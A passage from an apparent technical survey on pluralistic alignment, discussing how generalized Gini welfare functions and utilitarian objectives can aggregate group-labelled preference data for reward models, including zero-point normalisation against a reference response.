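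*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) also adopts a utilitarian objective, a weighted sum of individual welfares. It represents a model by a vector of its impacts and treats each person's welfare as a linear function of that vector, so finding the best model means maximising a linear function over a convex set. A GGF of the same welfares would be concave on that set, so maximising it would still be a convex problem. The main obstacle to using a GGF in this framework is therefore measuring people's welfare on a common scale.

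### Group labels and a common zero

Labeling annotators by type solves part of the problem. With enough comparisons from each type, a designer can train a separate reward model for each and average them. Shirali and colleagues also give a method that trains the language model directly, using only comparisons on which all types agree. They tested it on Llama-3-8B with three simulated types, who liked long, short and medium-length text. The trained model's preferences agreed with the true average in 71.7% of test cases, compared with 67.4% for standard training on anonymous data.

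Labels are not enough for a GGF, because they leave each group's constant unknown. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) proves that, after each party's reward has been estimated, learning a policy has the same statistical rate for Nash, utilitarian and egalitarian welfare. The Nash and egalitarian results can hold only if some convention fixes each party's zero. *Optimal Voting* (2026), which is not about language models, needs no labels because it assumes a known probability distribution over voters' utilities. This distribution supplies the zero points missing from the votes, so one can choose the option with the highest expected egalitarian welfare given the votes.

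A designer could also set every group's reward for a reference response to zero and apply the GGF to the gains over it. This removes the unknown constants, but it favours the reference. In the table, with Response 1 as the reference, Response 2 has gains of (5, −3), which score −0.6 with weights (0.7, 0.3), so Response 1 wins. With Response 2 as the reference, Response 1 has gains of (−5, 3), which score −2.6, so Response 2 wins. A GGF can never score both a list of gains and its negative above zero. If the reference is the current model's response, the rule therefore protects groups from losing what they already have, including any existing advantage of one group over another.
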